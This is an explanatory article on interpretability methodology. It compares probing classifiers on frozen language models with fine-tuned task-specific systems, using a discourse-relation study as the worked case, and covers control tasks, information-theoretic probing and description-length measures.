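# Comparing probes on frozen language models with fine-tuned task-specific systems

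## What a probe measures and what a fine-tuned system measures

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the internal states of a language model whose weights stay fixed. Researchers train probes to find out what a model has learned about grammar, meaning or the world. They often compare a probe's accuracy with that of a fine-tuned system, whose own weights are trained for the same task, and read the difference as evidence of what the language model knows. Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for discourse relations in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*. Discourse relations are the links between parts of a text, such as one sentence giving the cause of the events in another. The researchers trained probes on 23 language models and, for context, included a fine-tuned classifier that had won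 a 2021 competition on the task.

Probing and fine-tuning train different things, which affects what each score can show. Subtracting one score from the other can therefore mislead, even though both are percentages of correct answers.

### States, layers and weights

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the old ones, partly by mixing in information from other positions in the text, so the vector for "bank" ends up different in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. These vectors are the model's internal states. After the last layer, the model turns the final state into a score for every possible next token. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) probes a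 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers, in which each state is a list of 5,120 numbers.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training gradually adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. Pretraining is the long first round of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Freezing a model means keeping its weights unchanged while training something else.

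### A probing experiment

Belinkov's 2022 review, *Probing Classifiers*, defines a notation for probing experiments. The original model f maps a text x to an output, and its state at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g predicts the property z from f_l(x). The original model was trained on a dataset D_O, and the researcher trains and tests g on a dataset of labelled examples, D_P.

Suppose z is the tense of a sentence's main verb. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, probed for this in older networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They took sentences from a corpus of books and used an automatic parser to label each main verb as past or present. They used 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation (choosing settings) and 10,000 for testing. A probe that has only memorised its training sentences fails on the test sentences.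 No main verb appeared in more than one set, so a probe also could not succeed by memorising that "walked" is past.

The researcher then runs every sentence through the frozen model and stores the states at layer l. In a model with one state per token, a sentence of twenty tokens yields twenty vectors, but the probe takes only one as input. The readout is the rule for reducing these vectors to one. It may take the last token's state, the average of all the states, or the maximum of each coordinate across them.

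The simplest choice of g is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates for each possible label and predicts the label with the highest sum. Training compares each prediction with the correct label and adjusts only g's weights to reduce the error. The researcher then runs g on the test set and measures its accuracy, the share of correct predictions. Belinkov writes the result as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), which depends on the probe and the two datasets as well as on the model.

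A probe's result also depends on which part of the model the researcher probes. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares probes on the output of the final layer with probes on a different component at 60% of the model's depth. The probes at 60% depth scored 2.44 percentage points higher on average and did better on 21 of 24 tasks.

The exact definition of z can matter far more. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white scored between 62% and 75%, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model's states held a poor record of the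 board.

### A fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning, like probing, starts with a pretrained network and a set of labelled examples. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes a standard case in which BERT, a language model from 2018, learns to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The researcher attaches a linear classifier to the end of the network, which takes the first token's final-layer state and outputs a probability for each of the two labels.

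Up to this point the set-up is a probe. The difference is that each error now shifts the weights of BERT along with those of the classifier, so the states themselves change during training. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, measured how much. They trained small language models from scratch and then fine-tuned them to work out who did what to whom, by marking the words in a sentence that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?". On a similarity scale where 1 means that the states kept their geometry, the deeper layers fell to between 0.25 and 0.49. The largest model scored 44.7 with its layers frozen and 65.8 after full fine-tuning. (The score is F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the right ones.)

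A probe's score measures how easily a small classifier can predict a property z from a frozen model's internal states. A fine-tuned system's score measures how well a network can learn to predict z from the text when training can change all its weights. The second score depends on the starting weights, the labelled examples and the training procedure, so it does not separate what the network contained at the start from what it learned during fine-tuning.

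### Floors and ceilings

Belinkov asks whether a probe's score of 87.8 is high or low, which nobody can tell without something to compare it with. A floor is a deliberately weak comparison that the probe should beat. A ceiling, which Belinkov's review calls a "skyline", is a strong comparison meant to show how well the task can be done from the text.

Conneau and colleagues give a floor and a ceiling for each of their tasks. The floor shown below is a classifier that uses weighted word counts, and the ceiling is their estimate of a reasonable upper bound, based on human judgement.

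| Property | Floor | Ceiling | What 87.8 would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 97.8 | 100 | Worse than counting words |
| Tense of the main verb | 77.7 | 85.0 | Above the ceiling |
| Singular or plural subject | 68.9 | 88.0 | At the ceiling |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 49.5 | 98.0 | Far above the floor, ten points below the ceiling |

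A probe can score above the ceiling for tense because the labels came from a parser, and the probe can reproduce the parser's mistakes. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences by hand and found that the parser got 85.0% right, which is the figure used as the ceiling. The floor for tense is high because the verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb had the most common tense in the sentence, so the other verbs are usually enough to predict its tense.

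Another floor is the probe's score on a copy of the model with random weights. Random layers still carry information about the input forward, and a probe can often exploit it. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) shows that how much a probe can exploit varies by property. The study fed technical drawings, written out as text, to eight language models and probed for two properties. For the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, the probes scored 0.678 to 0.720 on the pretrained models and 0.475 to 0.546 on random copies (in macro-F1, a score averaged over the classes). For whether the drawing as a whole had too few constraints, enough or too many, they scored 0.718 to 0.739 on the pretrained models and 0.676 to 0.690 on the random copies. Pretraining added about 0.2 to the first score and only about 0.05 to the second, even though the pretrained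 models scored slightly higher on the second.

For some properties, probes on a randomised model score close to chance. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four kinds of probe for telling true statements from false ones scored 1.0 on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 on a randomised copy (0.5 is chance). A single random copy may be unusual, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares pretrained BERT with 100 random versions of it.

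As for ceilings, Belinkov lists human performance, the best published result, and a dedicated model trained to predict z from x without having to work from frozen states. A fine-tuned system belongs to the last kind. With a floor and a ceiling in hand, a researcher can work out what share of the distance between them the frozen model covers. Griffiths and Musolesi do this with a random copy as the floor, which scored 26.1 for their largest model:

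(frozen − floor) / (fine-tuned − floor) = (44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) = 0.47

For their smallest model, the three scores were 24.2, 36.4 and 44.6, which gives a share of 0.60. The larger model had a higher frozen score but a smaller share, because fine-tuning helped it much more. Griffiths and Musolesi left the token embeddings (the table of vectors that represent tokens as they enter the first layer) trainable, so the frozen score of 44.7 is not strictly the score of a probe on a frozen model. They did the same for the random copy, which makes its comparison with the frozen model fairer.

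Whether a fine-tuned system is a ceiling depends on how strong it is. Griffiths and Musolesi fine-tuned the same model they had frozen, so the fine-tuned version had the same starting point and more freedom to adapt. If a researcher fine-tunes a small, older network and puts the probe on a model many times its size, the probe may well do better. The fine-tuned system is then more like a floor, and beating it shows much less.

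The comparison also depends on what is being predicted. Rubin and colleagues gave a model nine sentences, added a vector to its internal states at one of them, and trained a probe to identify that sentence. The text stayed the same, so a system that reads only the text can do no better than one in nine, however well it is fine-tuned.

### Three senses of "the model knows"

Even if the floor and ceiling are both sound and the probe does well, "the model knows z" could mean three things: that a classifier can decode z from the model's states, that the model uses z in its computation, or that the model can express z in its output.

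Harding gives three criteria for an internal state to represent a property z. To separate the first two, Harding divides the system at that state into an upstream part, which turns the text into the state, and a downstream part, which turns the state into an output. The information criterion is that the state carries information about z, and the use criterion is that the system uses this information to do its task. The third criterion is that the state must be able to misrepresent z, since misrepresentation is supposed to explain the system's failures. Philosophers disagree about the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has conditions close to Harding's first two but leaves out the third. Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and treat claims about the two as logically distinct.

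A probe on layer l depends only on that layer and those below it, so deleting every layer above l would ruin the language model without changing the probe's accuracy. A high score alone therefore cannot establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. To show that, researchers have to change the model's internal states and observe the effect on the output.

Expression can fail even when decoding works perfectly, and *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) explains how. Take a model that must choose between two answer tokens. Its final state h_L has thousands of coordinates, but the choice depends on a single number,

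m = u · h_L

where u is the difference between the output weights of the two tokens. If m is positive the model gives one answer, and if it is negative the other. A linear probe can look along any direction in the state, while the answer depends only on u. When z lies along some other direction, the probe finds it and the answer does not show it. (The paper uses "knows" for what a linear classifier can predict from the states, which is the first sense only.)

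A probe can score much higher than the model's own answers. When Liang and colleagues asked their eight models to name the relation between two shapes, the answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344, and Mistral-7B gave the same label 99.8% of the time. Probes on the same pairs scored 0.683 to 0.725. Rubin and colleagues found a similar gap early in pretraining, when a probe located the altered sentence in 98.3% of cases and the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe was correct in 99.1% of cases and the model in 89.6%.

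But these comparisons are uneven because the probes of Rubin and colleagues trained on 288 labelled trials at a time, while the model had to answer without any labelled examples. Some of the gap may come from that training. Training on labels also means that a good score needs care even in the first sense, because the probe may have learned the task itself, as *Designing and Interpreting Probes* points out. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random.

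A probe therefore gives direct evidence only about whether z can be decoded, and only if the probe did not learn most of the task itself. A separate fine-tuned system gives no direct evidence about the probed model in any of the three senses, because it is a different network with different states. When the two scores differ, the contents of the probed model's states may be the reason. But the gap could also arise because one system had more labelled examples, trained on more datasets or was tuned more carefully, because the fine-tuned system has a weaker encoder, or because a single run was lucky.

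## A worked case: 23 language models and one fine-tuned classifier of discourse relations

In Eichin and colleagues' study of discourse relations, the best probe scores 58.2%. This is higher than the fine-tuned classifier's score when a single model covers all the datasets (47.9%), but lower than its score when each dataset has its own model (65.7%). Only the classifier changes between the two comparisons, so it accounts for the different results.

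### Discourse relations and their labels

In the classification task, a system receives two pieces of text, called spans, and has to name the relation between them. Human annotators have already linked the spans, so the system does not have to work out which ones belong together. In one of the study's examples, "if the velocity increases, then the pressure falls", the relation is a condition because the first span states a condition for the second.

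The words "if" and "then" make this example easy. Linguists call such words connectives, and call a relation explicit when a connective marks it. In "She missed the train. Her alarm had not gone off", the relation is implicit, so the reader has to infer the cause. Implicit relations are much harder for machines. Braud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd Shared Task on Discourse Relation Parsing and Treebanking*, report on a competition in which the winning system correctly labelled 87.2% of explicit relations in a large set of English newspaper articles, but only 57.9% of implicit ones.

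That competition is called DISRPT, and Eichin and colleagues use its 2023 data, which consists of 26 datasets in 13 languages. Together they contain 224,281 labelled pairs of spans, 53.5% of them in English. The largest dataset, the English newspaper articles, has 47,851 pairs, and the smallest, a handful of English TED talks, has 529.

The datasets also follow four theories of discourse. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) arranges a whole text as a tree and defines relations by what the writer intends. The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) labels pairs of spans separately, with special emphasis on connectives. Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) builds graphs and defines its relations in formal logic. Discourse dependencies (DEP) link spans directly, without the intermediate nodes of a tree.

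Each annotation project has its own list of labels, and Braud and colleagues count 163 different labels across the 26 datasets. A condition can appear as "condition", "conditional", "Contingency.Condition" or "contingency-condition". A classifier trained on all the datasets would have to treat these as four different labels.

Eichin and colleagues therefore mapped every label to one of 17 shared ones. They put all the conditions into a class called contingency, goals and purposes into enablement, and summaries and restatements into reformulation. A classifier can then learn about conditions from Turkish examples and apply this to French ones.

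### The probe

The probes in this study take attention scores as input, whereas many other probes take state vectors. Attention scores determine how much information a language model draws from each earlier token when it computes a token's new vector. Every layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own scores. In the models studied, information moves between positions in the text only through attention. Eichin and colleagues argue that any prediction that relies on a discourse relation must therefore involve attention.

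The researchers run a whole document through the frozen model and store the scores. For each pair of spans, they then keep three numbers per head:

- D₁, the highest score between any two tokens of the first span
- D₂, the highest score between any two tokens of the second span
- C, the highest score between a token of the second span and a token of the first

A model with L layers and H heads per layer yields a vector **a** of 3LH numbers. The probe is a two-layer network that turns this vector into a score for each of the 17 labels:

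y = σ(W₂ tanh(W₁**a** + b₁) + b₂)

W₁ and W₂ are the probe's weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants learned with them, and tanh and σ are fixed functions that map their inputs to a limited range. The middle layer has 512 units. For a language model with 40 layers of 64 heads, **a** has 7,680 numbers and the probe has about 3.9 million weights. The researchers trained each probe on all the datasets together, repeated the training five times and averaged the results.

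The vector keeps only each head's maximum attention score between the two spans, not which words the head links. The probe therefore has no direct information about connectives such as "if" or "because", and can detect them only through their effect on the attention scores.

Eichin and colleagues also tried other readouts, and the choice made a real difference. Replacing the maximum with the mean lowered the score for Aya-23-35B, the model with the best probe, from 58.2 to 54.2. Keeping only the links between the spans lowered it to 53.7, and keeping only the links within them lowered it to 45.5. For Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, the probe scored 48.6 with the maximum and 47.8 with the mean. The pooled fine-tuned classifier scored 47.9, so for this model the readout alone decides which system comes out ahead. (The main results give 49.1 for the same model with the same readout, and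 the researchers do not explain the difference.)

### The reference system

The fine-tuned system, DisCoDisCo, won the 2021 edition of the competition. As Gessler, Behzad and colleagues (2021) describe in *DisCoDisCo at the DISRPT2021 Shared Task*, the system joins the two spans into one sequence, with a marker between them, and passes it through a pretrained BERT-family encoder. The encoder summarises the sequence in a single vector, from which a linear layer predicts the relation.

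The researchers chose an encoder for each language by comparing candidates on validation data. For example, they used a Basque BERT for Basque and a Russian one for Russian. Encoders did best when their pretraining had included predicting whether one sentence follows another, which resembles classifying the relation between two spans.

DisCoDisCo also receives two kinds of information beyond the text of the spans. One is the direction of the relation, which the annotators recorded. The system puts special symbols around the first span if the relation runs from the first to the second, and around the second span if it runs the other way.

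The system also uses hand-crafted features, including the document's genre, the distance between the spans, their positions in the document, the number of words they share and whether the same person produced both. Some features come from the annotation, such as the number of other units that depend on a span in an RST tree. The system combines the features into one vector and inserts it just before the first span.

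Gessler and colleagues selected the features separately for each dataset, because using every feature on every dataset could reduce accuracy considerably. Across the 16 datasets of 2021, the selected features raised average accuracy from 60.4% to 61.8%. They helped much more on a dataset of online chats, raising accuracy from 59.7% to 65.0%. The feature that marked whether the speaker had changed was especially useful there.

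Eichin and colleagues chose the older system, DisCoDisCo, because the 2023 winner had scored 3.6 points lower on the datasets that the two competitions shared. Metheniti, Braud and Muller (2024), in *Feature-augmented model for multilingual discourse relation classification*, call that comparison unfair because some datasets had changed between the competitions. DisCoDisCo is still a reasonable reference, but those changes weaken the evidence that it was the strongest system available.

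GU Corpling's *DisCoDisCo* (2021) trains a relation classifier on one dataset at a time. Eichin and colleagues adapted its code to train a single model on all the data, as they had done with the probes. This required an encoder that could handle every language, so they used XLM-RoBERTa-base, which has 279 million parameters and was trained on text in 100 languages. They also trained dataset-specific models with different encoders.

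### A win and a loss

Each headline score is a macro-average, the mean of the accuracies on the 26 datasets, so a Spanish test set with 159 pairs counts as much as a Russian one with 2,843. The table gives the macro-averages and the scores on five of the datasets, in percent.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B probe | Aya-23-35B probe | Pooled reference | Dataset-specific reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
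| English newspaper articles | 60.6 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 79.9 |
| French | 42.5 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 56.2 |
| Basque | 31.5 | 39.3 | 36.0 | 62.4 |
| Thai | 72.1 | 83.4 | 90.6 | 84.3 |
| Spanish (smaller dataset) | 63.5 | 69.7 | 46.5 | 66.0 |
| **Macro-average, all 26** | **49.1** | **58.2** | **47.9** | **65.7** |

Fourteen of the 23 probes have a higher macro-average than the pooled reference. The other nine are the probes on all five BLOOM models and on the four other models with fewer than three billion parameters. No probe has a higher macro-average than the dataset-specific reference.

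The results for individual datasets are almost as lopsided. The Aya-23-35B probe beats the pooled reference on 25 of the 26 datasets but beats the dataset-specific reference on only one, the smaller Spanish dataset. The Llama-3.2-3B probe beats the pooled reference on only 15 datasets and loses on 11, and its average lead of 1.2 points may be no larger than the variation between training runs.

The pooled reference beats the best probe only on the Thai dataset. Annotators of that dataset labelled only explicit relations, so every pair has a connective. A system that takes the words as input can learn directly which connectives signal which relations, while the probe receives only attention scores. This may explain why the reference does so well on Thai, although nobody has tested it.

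Most of Eichin and colleagues' conclusions about language models come from comparing probes with one another, not with the fine-tuned classifier. They find that larger models generally do better. They also argue that training on many languages helps, partly because the probe on Phi-4, which supports only English, scored 51.6, while the probe on the similarly sized but multilingual Qwen2.5-14B scored 54.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. When the researchers probed Aya-23-35B one layer at a time, accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. For Turkish and Thai, it then dropped by almost 50% in the higher layers.

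The fine-tuned system, DisCoDisCo, has the narrower role of putting the probes' scores in context. Eichin and colleagues point out that "even the Llama3-3B probe" outperforms the pooled version. They also report that the dataset-specific version scores 17.8 points higher than the pooled one, and they take this as a sign that the probes generalise across languages in a way that DisCoDisCo does not. The dataset-specific version's score of 65.7% rules out concluding from the first comparison that a frozen language model already holds more information about discourse than fine-tuning can teach a dedicated classifier.

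### How the systems differ

The best probe and the two versions of the reference differ in far more than whether the language model is frozen.

| | Aya-23-35B probe | Pooled reference | Dataset-specific reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the pretrained network | 35 billion | 279 million | Varies |
| Encoder or language model | One multilingual model | XLM-RoBERTa-base | Differs between datasets |
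| Weights that training changes | The probe's only | Encoder and classifier | Encoder and classifier |
| Pooling of datasets | All together | All together | One model per dataset |
| Runs | Five, averaged | Not reported | Not reported |
| Text seen | Up to 3,400 tokens of the document | The two spans | The two spans |
| Direction marks | None | In the original design; not reported here | In the original design; not reported here |
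| Features and metadata | None | In the original design; not reported here | In the original design; not reported here |
| Labels | 17 shared labels | 17 shared labels | Probably the same 17 |

The pooled reference matches the probe in training data and labels, but its network is far smaller and it is given less text. The dataset-specific reference also differs in pooling. The encoder matters too, because XLM-RoBERTa-base replaced the encoders that Gessler and colleagues had picked for each language.

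"One model per dataset" is also not quite accurate for four of the datasets, which have no training data. The competition's organisers included them to test how well systems perform on unfamiliar material. In 2023 the winning team used models trained on other datasets for these four. Eichin and colleagues write that they followed the competition's set-up, but they do not specify which models they used for the four. Excluding these datasets changes the result only slightly, with the dataset-specific reference averaging about 66% and the best probe about 58%.

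Several entries in the table are uncertain because the paper does not give the details. These may be in the code repository, MaiNLP's *discourse_probes* (2025), whose README explains how to reproduce the experiments.

The README describes one script that converts the data to the 17 labels and creates a directory for each dataset, and a second that combines the converted datasets for the pooled model. Each dataset therefore existed in converted form before pooling. But the training command is only for the pooled model, and neither the README nor the paper states that the dataset-specific models used the converted versions.

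They probably did, since the data were ready and the paper lists the scores side by side, but the scores don't confirm it. On the 16 datasets that were also in the 2021 competition, the new dataset-specific models average 64.0%, compared with 61.8% for the originals. The increase could come from merging labels, which should make the task easier, but some of the datasets also changed between the two editions.

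The README does not list the features that the pooled model kept. The combined files include the grammatical annotation and the column that records direction, so the model could have used both. Gessler and colleagues had selected features separately for each dataset, so Eichin and colleagues must have made a new choice for the pooled model, but they do not report it.

The researchers do not state how many times they trained either version of the reference, but the published scores suggest one run each. The smaller Spanish dataset has 159 test pairs, and a single run must get a whole number of them right. The pooled reference's 46.5% corresponds to 74 correct answers, and the dataset-specific reference's 66.0% to 105. The best probe's 69.7%, which is an average of five runs, does not correspond to any whole number.

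The pattern holds for all five test sets with fewer than 300 pairs. All ten reference scores fit a whole number of correct answers, and none of the five scores for the best probe does. Averages over runs with different results would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so each reference score very probably comes from a single run or from repeated runs that gave identical results. Identical runs are plausible because the original 2021 scores on four of these test sets also fit whole numbers, even though Gessler and colleagues describe them as averages of five runs.

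### What each system gets to read

The language model processes the document, while DisCoDisCo receives only the two spans. Eichin and colleagues gave most of the models up to 4,000 tokens at a time, but limited Aya-23-35B and the two largest models to 3,400 to save memory. They split longer documents into overlapping windows. The probe uses only attention scores within and between the two spans, but the model computes those scores after processing the preceding text.

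Earlier text can help identify a relation. Gessler and colleagues give an example from a work of fiction: "Then she lets go and falls. You scream." The annotators labelled the scream as a result of the fall, but DisCoDisCo predicted a sequence of events, probably because of the word "then". A reader who knew the story so far would be less likely to make this mistake. Access to earlier text favours the probe in both comparisons, but the size of the advantage is unknown because Eichin and colleagues did not test a probe on a model that had read only the two spans.

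Direction marks and features favour the reference, and Metheniti and colleagues measured their effects. They trained pooled models on the 16 datasets of 2021, using the same encoder as the pooled reference, and varied the models' inputs.

| Input to the pooled XLM-RoBERTa-base model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The two spans only | 57.2 |
| With direction marks | 62.1 |
| With direction marks and tags for language, dataset and framework | 64.1 |
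| With direction marks, tags and DisCoDisCo's features | 65.9 |

Direction marks alone added 4.9 points, four times the Llama-3.2-3B probe's lead over the pooled reference. They help because direction can make some labels much less likely. For instance, an elaboration usually comes after the statement it adds to, so a relation that runs the other way is probably something else. The marks come from human annotators, and Metheniti and colleagues note that a program analysing a new text by itself would not have them.

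If both versions of the reference kept their direction marks and features, they had information that the probes lacked. That would make the probes' win over the pooled version more impressive and their loss to the dataset-specific version less damaging. The best probe lost by 7.5 points, which is less than the 8.8 points that the marks and features added in total in the experiment by Metheniti and colleagues.

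Subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, however, because the 8.8 points come from pooled models, fewer datasets and a set of 102 labels, and include dataset tags that DisCoDisCo never had. In the original dataset-specific models, the features added only 1.4 points on average. A fair estimate would require retraining the reference without the extra information, or giving the probe the same information by adding the direction and the features to its input vector. The second option takes little compute, because the attention scores are already stored and only the small probe needs retraining.

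### What the shared labels hide

The probe and the pooled reference use the same 17 labels, which makes their scores comparable, but the labels are not consistent across datasets. The mapping puts the RST label "joint", for spans of equal weight placed side by side, in the class "structuring". It puts "joint-other", a similar label in one English dataset, in "topic-change", along with the PDTB label for spans that add to each other. Two clauses joined by "and" can therefore have different correct labels depending on which project annotated them.

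A pooled classifier can get both cases right only by identifying the dataset from the language, subject or style. Some of the accuracy of a pooled probe or a pooled reference may therefore come from recognising datasets. A dataset-specific model avoids this conflict because it is trained on only one project's conventions.

The probe labelled most comparisons, which point out a similarity, as adversatives, which point out a contrast. Eichin and colleagues looked at these cases and found that some datasets do not separate similarities from differences. The mapping cannot restore a distinction that the annotators never made, so some of these errors come from the labels and would remain even with a better language model.

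The mapping also merges some relations that the original annotators distinguished, such as concession and contrast, so a classifier can choose the right one of the 17 labels without telling those relations apart. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that their labels simplify the original theories to some extent. A probe that scores 58.2% on the merged labels might do considerably worse on the original ones, and so might the reference.

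The competition has since adopted shared labels as well. Its 2025 edition used a unified set of 17 labels for 39 datasets in 16 languages, according to *CLaC at DISRPT 2025* (2025), which describes one of the competing systems. Researchers who probe a language model on the 2025 data can therefore compare it with systems fine-tuned on those same labels.

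## How much each system learns from the labelled examples

A probe and a fine-tuned system both learn from labelled examples, so neither score measures only what a model learned in pretraining. In Eichin and colleagues' study of discourse relations, the probes and the pooled reference had the same training pairs, but we can't tell from this how much those pairs contributed to each score. To find out, researchers can replace the labels with random ones, train on fewer examples, or train a weaker system on the same examples.

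### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They started with part-of-speech tagging, in which a classifier labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A language model cannot have learned these labels in pretraining, so the probe can get them right only by identifying the word from the model's hidden state and having learned its label from the training set.

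Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

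The probe with 1,000 hidden units has roughly 1.1 million weights, and the linear probe has about 46,000. The extra weights raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. This low selectivity shows that the larger probe could have memorised the real labels, but not that it did. Its score of 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

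The choice is harder when the flexible probe is clearly more accurate. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find which word each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe scored 89.0% and a flexible one 92.3%, but the flexible probe scored higher on random labels (93.0%). They accept that a researcher might still prefer the flexible probe, because the simple one misses some information about sentence structure.

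A discourse probe with millions of weights could memorise a great deal. Testing whether it does would require a different control task, because the same pair of spans hardly ever occurs twice. A researcher could assign a random label to each word that can open the second span, then give every pair the label of the word that opens its second span. The probe receives only attention scores, so it might do badly on this task. If it did, memorised words would be unlikely to explain its accuracy on the real labels.

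Control tasks are less useful for the reference system, because fine-tuning can fit a large network even to random labels. A high control score would therefore not show how much of the real task the system had learned from its labels.

### The case for the strongest probe

Not everyone agrees that a probe should be simple. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always choose the most accurate probe they can train. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which the states R reduce the uncertainty about the labels T. A probe gives a lower limit on this quantity:

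I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label without access to the states, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss in bits. The difference, H(T) − H_q(T | R), is a lower bound on the information the states carry about the label. Better predictions reduce the loss and bring the bound closer to the true value, so a deliberately weak probe underestimates that information.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. The best solution is a lookup table that returns the memorised label for every known word and the most common label for the rest. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that memorise badly, although knowing a language involves memorising many words.

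The two sides draw opposite lessons from the same mistakes. Hewitt and Liang's flexible probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural, and their linear probe did this less often. They suspect that the flexible probe combined separate cues for names and plurals, and so gave a less faithful picture of the model. Pimentel and colleagues see the mistakes as a reason to use a better probe.

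Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between what the states contain and what the probe learns. They split the probe's loss into three parts:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The last term is the extra loss from the probe's predictions falling short of the best possible ones. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.) A low loss can come from states that carry a lot of information or from a probe that has learned to use them well, and the loss alone does not separate these two causes.

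Pimentel and colleagues use a control that keeps the labels but replaces the states with less informative ones. Zhu and Rudzicz show that the two controls have the same error in theory, apart from terms that do not affect the choice of probe. After testing more than 10,000 probe settings, they also write that the two criteria for choosing a probe "highly agree" in practice. But the rank correlations, where 1 means that both criteria put the probes in the same order, were only 0.16 for English, 0.14 for Spanish and 0.09 for French. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this good agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gives similar correlations, between 0.06 and 0.18. Even so, researchers using different criteria could easily pick different probes.

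Much of the dispute depends on whether a researcher wants to know how much information the states contain or how easy it is to extract. The strongest probe is the right tool for measuring how much information they contain. It is less helpful in a comparison with fine-tuning, because a language model's states contain, in theory, the same information as the text, so a strong enough probe could do whatever a fine-tuned system does. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend that future work concentrate on ease of extraction. One way to measure this is to count the labels a probe needs.

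### Learning curves and description length

A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of training examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reduces this curve to a single number, the description length of the labels.

Suppose Alice has a model's states and the correct labels, while Bob has only the states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With the online code, she sends them in blocks:

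1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any compression. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, with the same random seed, so they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave a probability of p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 bits for 0.99.
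4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

The total is the online codelength:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels of the next block. A probe that learns the task from few examples compresses most of the labels well, so its codelength is short. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version of this method that updates the probe after every label.

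An example with invented numbers shows what codelength adds to accuracy. A probe and a fine-tuned system learn to choose between two labels from the same 1,600 examples, and both reach a final accuracy of 95%. For simplicity, each system's confidence always equals its accuracy, so a system that is right 90% of the time gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9. The average codelength per label is then 0.97 bits at 60% accuracy, 0.88 bits at 70%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.29 bits at 95%.

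| Labels used for training | Labels sent next | Probe's accuracy | Probe's bits | Fine-tuned system's accuracy | Fine-tuned system's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 200 | 200 | 95% | 57 | 70% | 176 |
| 400 | 400 | 95% | 115 | 90% | 188 |
| 800 | 800 | 95% | 229 | 95% | 229 |
| **Total** | **1,600** | | **548** | | **790** |

Without compression, the labels would take 1,600 bits to encode. Both systems reached the same final accuracy, but the probe needed 200 labels to reach 95% and the fine-tuned system needed 800. The property was easier to extract from the frozen states than to learn through fine-tuning.

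Codelength can also reveal memorising that accuracy misses. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the online codelength was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones, because the probe needed many more examples to learn the random labels. On the next layer up, the codelength was 515 kilobits for the random labels and 96 for the real ones. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but codelength was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

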